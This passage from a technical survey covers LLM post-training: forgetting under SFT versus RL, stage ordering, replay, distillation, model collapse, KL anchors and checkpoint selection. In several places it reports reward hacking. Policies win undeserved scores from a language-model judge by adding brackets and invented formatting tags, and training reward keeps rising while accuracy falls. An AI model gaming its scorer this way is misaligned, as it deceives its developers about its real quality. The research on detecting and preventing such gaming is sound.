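where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts. This common shift favours the new answers but preserves the differences between the old facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, normalisation inside the network reverses the shift. Changes specific to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. Removing the common shift from the trained model prevented the collapse, which is good evidence for this explanation. Most of the experiments used invented biographies, however, and a skill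 such as rhyming may behave differently from a fact.

Developers can identify a trade-off by explicitly asking for the old behaviour, then training copies of the model with different rewards. If a model rewarded for brevity still writes a thorough explanation on request, it has kept the skill. If copies trained with a smaller reward for brevity give longer answers again, the reward caused the change.

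Training for Llama 2-Chat V3 restarted from the base model, so it did not overwrite weights from V1 or V2, and V3 may never have learned to rhyme as well as they did. Developers could test this by training both V3 and the base model on a small set of poems. If V3 improved no faster than the base model, it probably had little hidden rhyming skill.

Tests of stored knowledge would miss a loss like this. Most earlier studies of forgetting focused on such knowledge, according to *CapTrack* (2026), which also tests behaviour and task execution.

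### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Two teams compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning (RL), and both found that RL preserved old skills better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at the same accuracy on the new task. RL left the old scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them as it improved accuracy on the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics. In a separate SFT test on science questions, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off.

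Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game (Countdown). For SFT, they used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The table shows changes in percentage points for the larger models. A negative drop means that the old skills improved.

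| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: average drop elsewhere | RL: gain on new task | RL: average drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
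| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on Countdown also cut the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, from 41.6% to zero. After RL on the same game, it was 42.0%. The model may have scored zero because it answered everything in the game's format, in which case its chat skill was hidden rather than erased.

#### On-policy data

Both teams concluded that RL forgets less because it trains on the current policy's own answers. RL also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately. A method that trained only on the current policy's correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full RL. A method that used right and wrong answers from other sources forgot about as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from RL, which made little difference except when they trained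 Llama models on IFEval.

The mathematics gives some intuition. Let $p$ be the policy's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $S$ the set of correct answers. For any distribution $q$ that produces only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The first term on the right is zero when $q$ is the policy's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. Rejection sampling from the current policy therefore gives the closest possible target. If a quarter of the policy's answers are correct, the target is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ nats away. If a teacher always writes a kind of correct answer that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts, the target is at least 6.9 nats away.

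This result describes only the target, not what happens when a model trains repeatedly on a finite sample. Chen and colleagues also found that SFT on correct answers the original model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models learned IFEval and MMLU about as well as with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. For repeated post-training, this favours short rounds with fresh answers over long training on one old batch.

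#### Whether KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves from the original model on the new task, measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across SFT and RL in a small image-classification experiment, and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, SFT forgot even less than RL when its labels came from the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's. This is strong evidence that SFT need not forget more than RL if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

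The correlation between KL and forgetting was weaker, at 0.52, in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. When they trained a small Qwen model on MMLU, SFT on its own answers produced a KL of 3.0 nats and lowered its other scores by 14.0 points. SFT on a larger model's answers produced a higher KL of 9.2 nats but lowered those scores by only 11.9 points.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a clearer mismatch between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued with RL. The RL model retained more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger.

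The team suggests that RL preserved the model's internal circuits, the components that together carry out a task, better than SFT did. It identified 297 attention heads, about half of the total, as the original model's circuit for the science questions. The RL model's circuit contained about 68% of these heads, and the SFT model's about 52%. Because the circuits are so large, random sets of heads of the same sizes would contain about 51% of the original circuit for RL and 46% for SFT, so the SFT figure is only slightly above chance.

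These results don't directly refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the old tasks instead of the new one. They also studied only one model, and their RL run started from the SFT model. But the mismatch and the weaker correlation that Chen and colleagues found together give good reason not to treat low KL as proof that a model has kept its skills.

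#### When SFT forgets

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that whether SFT causes broad forgetting depends on how well the teacher matches the student. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many of them but improved on some knowledge and planning tests. It also beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

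Their explanation is based on solution strategies, such as algebra or exhaustive search. RL can reinforce any strategy that gets the right answer, whereas SFT reinforces only the ones the teacher demonstrates. If a later task needs search and the teacher always used algebra, SFT may suppress search. RL can do this too if the training problems consistently favour algebra. In the experiments, RL on the same mathematics problems moved Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many other tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

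The match between teacher and student is a plausible explanation, but the two students differed in other ways. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so it had more post-training skills to lose. The SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs, which may have exaggerated the difference between the methods.

### Why the order of stages matters

Developers usually run SFT first and RL second. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* that reversing the order can damage what the model learned from RL. They found that SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer, and suggested that these larger changes overwrite the smaller ones.

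RL's weight changes were small, but the model depended on them. When the team randomly undid half of these changes, average accuracy on six reasoning tests fell from 35.5% to 29.9%. Undoing half of SFT's changes lowered accuracy only from 29.3% to 28.4%. This shows that RL's changes are easy to damage, but it doesn't show that later SFT damages them. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to forgetting. In the image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, and large changes sometimes caused none.

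In *TSRL*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, then trained it on household tasks in ALFWorld. The table shows success rates after each kind of ALFWorld training.

| Second stage | WebShop (old task) | ALFWorld (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 29.4% | 64.2% |
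| RL | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| SFT, then RL | 58.7% | 84.3% |
| RL with demonstrations on failures | 68.3% | 85.2% |

SFT more than halved the agent's success on the old task, and later RL recovered most of the loss. In the last row, the agent saw an expert demonstration only when all eight of its own attempts had failed, which kept the benefit of SFT on the new task without the forgetting. The damage also depended on the pair of tasks. When the tasks were reversed, SFT on WebShop lowered ALFWorld success only from 74.4% to 69.3%.

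Yuan and colleagues also limited SFT to problems the policy often failed. They trained only on the tokens where the model's predictions were least certain, and froze the weights that RL had changed the most. The resulting models reasoned well after training on far less data than earlier methods used, although a good overall score doesn't prove that overwriting was the original problem.

SFT after RL is not necessarily harmful. When Microsoft AI fine-tunes on an RL model's answers, it starts from a checkpoint that has had no RL, so there are no RL weights to overwrite. Both comparisons of SFT and RL support this approach. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL model's answers gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL, and Chen and colleagues found only slightly more forgetting. The main risk is then that the selected answers may leave out a skill, as Llama 2-Chat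 V3 illustrates.

### Protecting earlier skills

#### Replay

Replay is the simplest protection, but it works best for skills that the old data covers well. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. The developers mixed some of that data into their own fine-tuning set. They also added the unmodified Nemotron model's answers to general chat prompts, generated with and without step-by-step reasoning. Data like this starts out close to the model's own distribution, which should limit forgetting if the results of experiments with on-policy data carry over.

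Old answers can also bring back old faults, so developers should score replayed answers again with the current reward model.

#### Averaging weights

Another option is to average the weights from before and after a training stage, as Wolf and colleagues did for their blended starts. This needs no old data and almost no computing power, but the evidence is mixed. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which averaging reduced the forgetting caused by RLHF, but in their own tests even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still showed some forgetting. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints may have been too far apart, or that averaging works better with more than two models. A developer would need to test each averaged model as if it were new.

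#### Training by domain

Some developers run RL on one domain at a time so they can choose suitable settings for each. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from Nvidia, describes a sequence from general to specialised skills: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and finally software engineering. The preference stage comes first because it makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a fixed length limit.

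The developers expect later stages to do little damage, partly because the model keeps producing its old behaviours while they remain useful and because most domains reward similar qualities, such as accuracy. They expect forgetting when two domains reward opposite behaviour on similar prompts, for example short answers in one and detailed steps in the other. That would be a trade-off in the rewards, and reordering the stages might only change which behaviour is lost.

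In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still describe the training stages as highly resistant to forgetting, but they added a step to recover scores that fell as the training environments became more complex. In this step, they used the best checkpoint for each domain to teach the current model. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) also notes that small losses can accumulate over increasingly specialised stages.

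*GLM-5* (2026) puts a similar step at the very end of post-training, after finding that a sequence of RL stages can gradually degrade earlier skills. The model answers prompts from the earlier stages, and the final checkpoint of the matching stage acts as teacher. Each token $y_t$ then receives the advantage

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

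If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the advantage is 1.4 and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the advantage is −1.4. Unlike ordinary replay, this form of on-policy distillation does not train the student to copy old answers.

#### Separate specialists

Developers can avoid a long training sequence by training specialists separately and combining them. Merging their weights takes the least compute. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), however, merging often improves one domain and makes another worse, and SFT on one domain after another has the same problem. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers instead distilled five specialists into one model, using the specialist for each prompt's domain as the teacher.

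Distillation from several specialist teachers has become common in 2026. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes twelve such teachers, including separate ones for safety and for knowing when not to answer. Each has 250 billion parameters, so the developers keep one on the GPUs at a time and store copies of all twelve in ordinary memory. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also replaced a stage of mixed RL with distillation from several teachers.

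Merging and distillation may work best together. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) first merges the specialists to create a better student, then distils them into it on problems they solve and the student fails. With six specialists in text and image tasks, the final model kept 97.0% of their average improvement over the starting model, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. In a second test with five domains, the lead was much smaller, with 97.5% kept compared with 94.1%. The specialists must share the student's architecture and starting weights. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) also merges first, then adjusts how strongly each teacher influences the student based on the remaining gap in ability and any regressions.

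Distillation passes on a teacher's faults as well as its skills, so a specialist that has learned to cheat on tests may teach the student to cheat too. It also covers only skills for which there is a teacher and suitable prompts. A model could match all twelve specialists and still get worse at rhyming if none of them rhymed well. *Branch and Consolidate* uses a frozen copy of the student as an extra teacher, which can help preserve skills that no specialist covers if the frozen copy still has them.

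## Keeping human data and a fixed reference in the loop

A frozen copy of an earlier model can protect old skills because it does not change when the policy does. It is one example of an anchor, a source of information that the training loop did not generate. Anchors limit how far the loop can drift because of its own errors. Developers have four main kinds.

| Anchor | What it supplies | What it misses |
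|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | Kinds of answers that the policy no longer writes | Errors in the scorer |
| Human comparisons | Judgements of the policy's current answers | Faults that people like, or that both answers share |
| Pretraining text | General knowledge and a wide range of language | Which of two answers is better |
| KL penalty towards a fixed model | The earlier model's habits and range | Anything the earlier model got wrong |

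Of the four, only fresh human comparisons can directly address a fault the policy has just learned. The other three mostly preserve something from before the fault appeared.

To use pretraining text as an anchor, developers add a term to the RL objective that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary documents well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}[\log \pi_\theta(z)].$$

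In 2022, OpenAI added a term for predicting pretraining text to the training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to limit drops in scores on standard language tests. The term protects knowledge and fluency, but a model can predict encyclopedia articles well and still flatter its users. Recent web text is also less reliable as a human reference than it used to be, since models wrote some of it.

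### The dispute over model collapse

The best-known argument for keeping human data comes from research on model collapse, in which models get worse as each one trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. A model first loses rare material, and later its outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary very little.

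Rare material disappears through sampling alone. If a certain kind of sentence makes up one in 10,000 of a model's outputs, a sample of 5,000 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none. A model that learned only from that sample, and copied it exactly, would never write such a sentence, and neither would later models trained only on its outputs.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next model on that replacement. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity on the test set from 115 to 34, but training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

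In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that replacing the data is unrealistic, because old text stays on the web when new text arrives. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories, sampled a new collection of the same size from each model, and either replaced the old data or added to it. Test error rose with every replacement, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. In a similar experiment with an image model, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and rarer details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

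The original stories worked as an anchor in the language experiment because they came from outside the loop, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not humans, had written them.

#### The regression result

A simple case explains the difference. A linear model learns a relationship from $T$ noisy examples with $d$ input features. It then labels the same inputs itself, with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the next model learns from those labels. Let $w^*$ be the true relationship, $E_i$ the noise added in round $i$, and $A$ the fixed matrix that turns labels into a fitted model. After $n$ rounds,

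$$\text{replace: } \hat w_n = w^* + A\sum_{i=1}^n E_i \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \hat w_n = w^* + A\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{E_i}{i}.$$

With replacement, every round's noise stays in the model at full strength. With accumulation, round $i$ contributes only a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so its noise shrinks by that factor. The expected squared error depends on the squares of these factors:

$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

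The formula for replacement comes from *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024), and *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the error diverges both on average and with probability one. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle row shows the case where the data is replaced each time, but with enough new data to match the size of the accumulated set.

| Round | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
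|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace, with a growing dataset | 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulate | 1 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. By the tenth round of accumulation, the original data makes up 10% of the pool, the same share that Shumailov and colleagues found nearly enough. The two teams also measure success differently. Bounded error means the model stops getting worse, but its error can level off 64% above the first model's.

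*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies a stricter standard, under which the model must keep improving as data is added. If a share $p$ of the training data comes from a model with a systematic error of size $c$, the test error cannot fall below a level proportional to $p^2c^2$, however much data there is. A small synthetic share therefore does little damage, but adding more data at the same share does not remove it. Systematic error is closer to what happens in post-training than random noise is, because a reward model's mistakes also tend to be in the same direction each time.

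#### Adding new outside data every round

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a loop that receives some new real data in every round but can't tell it apart from generated data. Their model estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution from everything collected so far. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

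$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\alpha_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the synthetic share of the batch added in round $t$, $n_t$ is the size of that batch, and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pool after adding it. Any fixed share of real data satisfies this. With equal batches, even a share that falls like $1/\ln(t+2)$ is enough, but one that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ is too small.

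Post-training has perhaps half a dozen rounds, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, as it would with real data alone. At 75% synthetic it takes four times as much, at 90% 32 times, and at 99% about $10^{15}$ times. In the team's simulation, the error at 90% synthetic rose by 25% before it started to fall. A small share of human data may therefore prevent collapse in theory but help very little over the few rounds of a real pipeline.

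### Why selection changes the answer

These results don't cover training on outputs selected by a scorer, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues explicitly left human filtering of outputs, as in RLHF, for later work. Selection can make a flaw more common much faster than sampling noise does, so an anchor strong enough for training on unselected outputs may be too weak for post-training.

A small extension of the earlier odds model, in which selection keeps flawed answers $w$ times as readily as sound ones, shows by how much. Suppose that a share $h$ of each round's data is human-written and free of the flaw. If the next policy copies the mixture exactly, the share of flawed answers becomes

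$$p_{t+1} = (1-h)\,\frac{w\,p_t}{1-p_t+w\,p_t}.$$

While the flaw is rare, each round multiplies it by $(1-h)w$, so stopping its growth takes a human share of at least $1-1/w$.

| Advantage of flawed answers, $w$ | Human share needed to stop growth | Eventual share of flawed answers with 10% human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 17% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |

Ten per cent human data can offset a slight bias in the scorer but not a strong one. Human comparisons correct a rewarded flaw more efficiently because they change $w$. If retraining the reward model on these comparisons brings $w$ below one, the flaw disappears even without human-written answers. Human-written answers are more useful for restoring variety that selection has removed.

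#### Selection as a source of information

A good scorer is also an anchor, since its choices carry information that the policy lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, added an outside verifier to the regression loop. It accepts or rejects each generated example using an estimate $\theta_c$ of the true relationship, which may be wrong. They prove that the model moves towards $\theta_c$ over repeated rounds, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. With a stricter verifier, the model approaches the same $\theta_c$ faster.

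This can make a loop appear to work for several rounds before it goes wrong. In an invented example, the correct value is 0, the verifier treats 1 as correct, the model starts at −2, and each round halves the model's distance from 1.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Error | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |

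The error falls for two rounds and then rises, although neither the verifier nor the procedure has changed.

Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image model that started with only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model's outputs improved over 40 rounds and came close to those of a model trained on all 60,000, with a distance score of 21.2 compared with 17.6 (lower is better). With weaker verifiers, the outputs stopped improving early or got worse. The team also had a 135-million-parameter language model summarise news articles, and trained it on the summaries that best matched human-written ones. Quality rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds, while training on unfiltered summaries hardly changed it. The verifier compared every summary with a human-written one, so the loop relied on a lot of human information even though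 its training data was synthetic.

#### How little outside data can be enough

In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) ask how good outside answers have to be if developers can check quality perfectly. In each round of their procedure, the model answers every training prompt $k$ times, and the correct answers join the dataset. An outside source then answers the prompts on which the model failed every time. If at least a fraction $\beta$ of those outside answers is correct, the final model answers all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts correctly, with high probability, after about

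$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon) + 2}{\beta} + 1 \quad\text{rounds, with}\quad k \ge \frac{2\ln T + \ln(\text{number of prompts})}{\beta}.$$

This assumes the developers give the outside answers a small weight in training, equal to $\varepsilon$. For 10,000 prompts and a 1% error target, training needs 16 rounds and 30 answers per prompt if the source is right half the time. If the source is right 5% of the time, training still succeeds but needs 147 rounds and 384 answers per prompt.

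The theorem is encouraging for mathematics and programming, where good checks exist, but its assumptions are hard to meet elsewhere. The check must never be wrong, and the source must correctly answer a fraction $\beta$ of whatever prompts remain, so annotators who can answer only the easy ones would not qualify. The guarantee also covers only the training prompts.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested a loop in which the model writes new questions and a stronger outside model supplies checked answers. Each round restarts from the same base model and trains on all the data so far. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on accumulated synthetic data for school mathematics, some skills that were already strong improved, but weak ones such as algebra and scheduling got worse despite the checked answers. A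 model that writes its own questions tends to write them about what it already does well.

The team therefore aimed new questions at the model's failures and kept those on which its plausible answers disagreed. This raised Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average score on four reasoning tests from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for training on human data. Qwen-3-1.7B rose from 59.5% to 61.5%, compared with 60.7% for human data. The differences are small, but they suggest that well-chosen questions with reliable answers can replace human examples on tasks like these, although the training was still anchored by the stronger model that supplied the answers.

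### Fixed and moving KL references

A KL penalty needs no new data, but its effect over several rounds depends on which policy it uses as the reference. A penalty towards the original policy $\pi_0$ limits the total drift, while one towards the previous round's policy limits only the change in each round. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice as a setting for developers to tune.

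Suppose that the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. With a fixed reference, every later round gives the same policy again. With a moving reference, the next round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ once more, and after $i$ rounds

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,i\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With a moving reference, the optimal policy after $i$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ is the same as the optimal policy after a single round with a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$. For example, ten rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

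In the earlier example, one in 1,000 of the original policy's answers contains a needless apology, and these answers score half a point too high. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of answers with an apology changes as follows.

| Reference | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Previous round's policy | 0.27% | 2.0% | 13% | 52% | 96% |

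A developer who monitored only the distance from the current reference would see little reason to worry. No round moves the policy by more than about 0.12 nats, yet after ten rounds it is 6.4 nats from the original. Recording the distance from the original model takes little extra work and would reveal the drift, even if the penalty uses a newer reference.

#### When a moving reference helps

Drift is harmful only if it makes the model worse, and a fixed reference limits improvements as well as faults. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two options on summarisation, using a separate gold reward model to evaluate the results. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries.

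| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference reset during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no value of $\beta$ with a fixed reference did as well as resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. The team's explanation is that late in each round, after the reward has levelled off, the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate on answers from such regions, so the next round starts with a more reliable scorer. This also fits earlier reweighting experiments by some of the same researchers, in which moving the reference produced most of the gain.

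The advantage of resets was less clear on general instructions, where they did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three Qwen models and worse for the other two. Resets have also done poorly when the policy had already gone wrong, as in the continued runs by Wolf and colleagues, or when the preferences always favoured the newest model, as in the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues.

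### Which anchors developers use now

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Nvidia describes a compromise in which it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a KL coefficient of just 0.0001 and replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving. It had found that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on and shrink the updates. One such replacement restored coding performance after a sharp decline, but Nvidia cleared the optimiser's internal state at the same time, so the new reference may not fully explain the recovery.

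Nvidia could use a weak KL anchor because the rewards anchored the model strongly. The model trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and programs checked the answers. Many of the mathematics and programming problems came from human competitions, so human knowledge entered the loop through the problems and their answer keys. The developers started with 274,000 science problems whose solutions had been extracted automatically from existing texts. They kept only 25,000, using GPT-4o to check that each solution agreed with an answer from DeepSeek-R1.

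Other developers, including ByteDance and the GLM-4.5 team, have gone further and dropped the KL penalty from some of their RL. Ackermann and colleagues report that the Olmo team did the same, while the developers of Kimi kept the penalty for stability. GLM-5 and some other recent pipelines also use fixed models as teachers.

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, says that model-written answers have largely replaced human ones in SFT, because strong models write better examples than most people can at scale. For preference data, academic studies often find AI comparisons about as good as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that, in some settings, a checked subset of model-written data has outperformed the full human-written dataset.

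Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry because it mostly affects a single model that trains on its own unfiltered output. That is a fair description of collapse, but the filters that prevent it can still spread a flaw if they select for it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more cautious and recommends real data in every round, a cap on the synthetic share, and one frozen, human-trained model wherever several models learn from each other. Much of its evidence comes from image generators and simple mathematical models, so it offers little guidance on how high to set the cap for a chat model.

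### What anchors cost

Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI comparison less than a cent. At those prices, a dataset the size of Llama 2-Chat's, with 1.4 million comparisons, would cost at least $1.4 million from people and less than $14,000 from a model. He notes that recent studies favour giving the hardest comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI.

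He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. Combining many labels reduces noise but not bias. If annotators are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of 25 is right about 94% of the time. Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly doesn't correct a systematic error.

But people share biases too. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with links that did not work, and people who vote on model answers tend to favour longer ones. Adding more annotators of the same kind would produce the same preferences.

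A KL penalty costs little money but can limit how much a policy improves. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics, once with a rule-based check of the answers and once with a small language model as the judge. The table shows accuracy on the test set.

| | 0.5B, rule-based check | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule-based check | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
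| RL, no penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| RL with KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| RL with gradient penalty | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With a reliable check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the judge, it kept the larger model from failing badly. Although the judge could see the correct answers, policies learned to get undeservedly high scores from it by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The last row replaces the KL penalty with one on the size of the reward's gradient, which steers the policy away from regions where small changes to its weights sharply change the reward. This method did best in every column, without tying the policy to its starting point. It could still fail if the scorer consistently overrates a whole class of wrong answers, because the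 reward for those answers would be high and stable.

Human-written answers can also limit how good a model gets, as Meta found once Llama 2-Chat's answers often matched its annotators'. Yang and colleagues argue that human comparisons may eventually reach a similar limit, because people give less useful feedback on work that is as good as their own or better. Checks that do not depend on annotators' skill, such as running a program or verifying a proof, can still provide outside information past that point, but only for tasks that allow them.

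## Choosing which checkpoint to keep and when to stop

Even with a good anchor, developers must choose which checkpoint to build on at the end of every round. A training run saves many checkpoints, but the next round usually uses only one, either by continuing from its weights or by training on its answers. If that checkpoint has started to exploit its scorer, the next round inherits the exploit, even if developers also saved a sound checkpoint from a few hundred steps earlier.

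### Why the training reward favours exploitation

The training reward is the most convenient guide because developers record it anyway, but it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall. In the earlier example based on the RL law of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward fell from a peak of about 1.8 to 0.8. If the reward model's score rises throughout, a developer who relies on it will keep the last checkpoint, which has less than half the gold reward of the best one.

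*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with a reward for agreeing with its own majority vote. At first the model did as well on three competition tests as one trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy then declined while its reward kept rising, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have meant keeping one from after the decline.

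Careful tuning only delayed the collapse. With the most stable settings the team found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive.

The training reward is less misleading when the scorer is accurate. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained three models of up to about a billion parameters on mathematics and saved ten checkpoints per run. They compared the usual ways of choosing a checkpoint with their own, which counts the training reward only on the questions where the model was least certain. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after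 training on GSM8K, averaged over three runs.

| Checkpoint chosen by | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 19.7% | 75.4% | 18.5% |
| Validation reward | 21.5% | 75.4% | 18.2% |
| Always the last | 21.0% | 75.1% | 17.5% |
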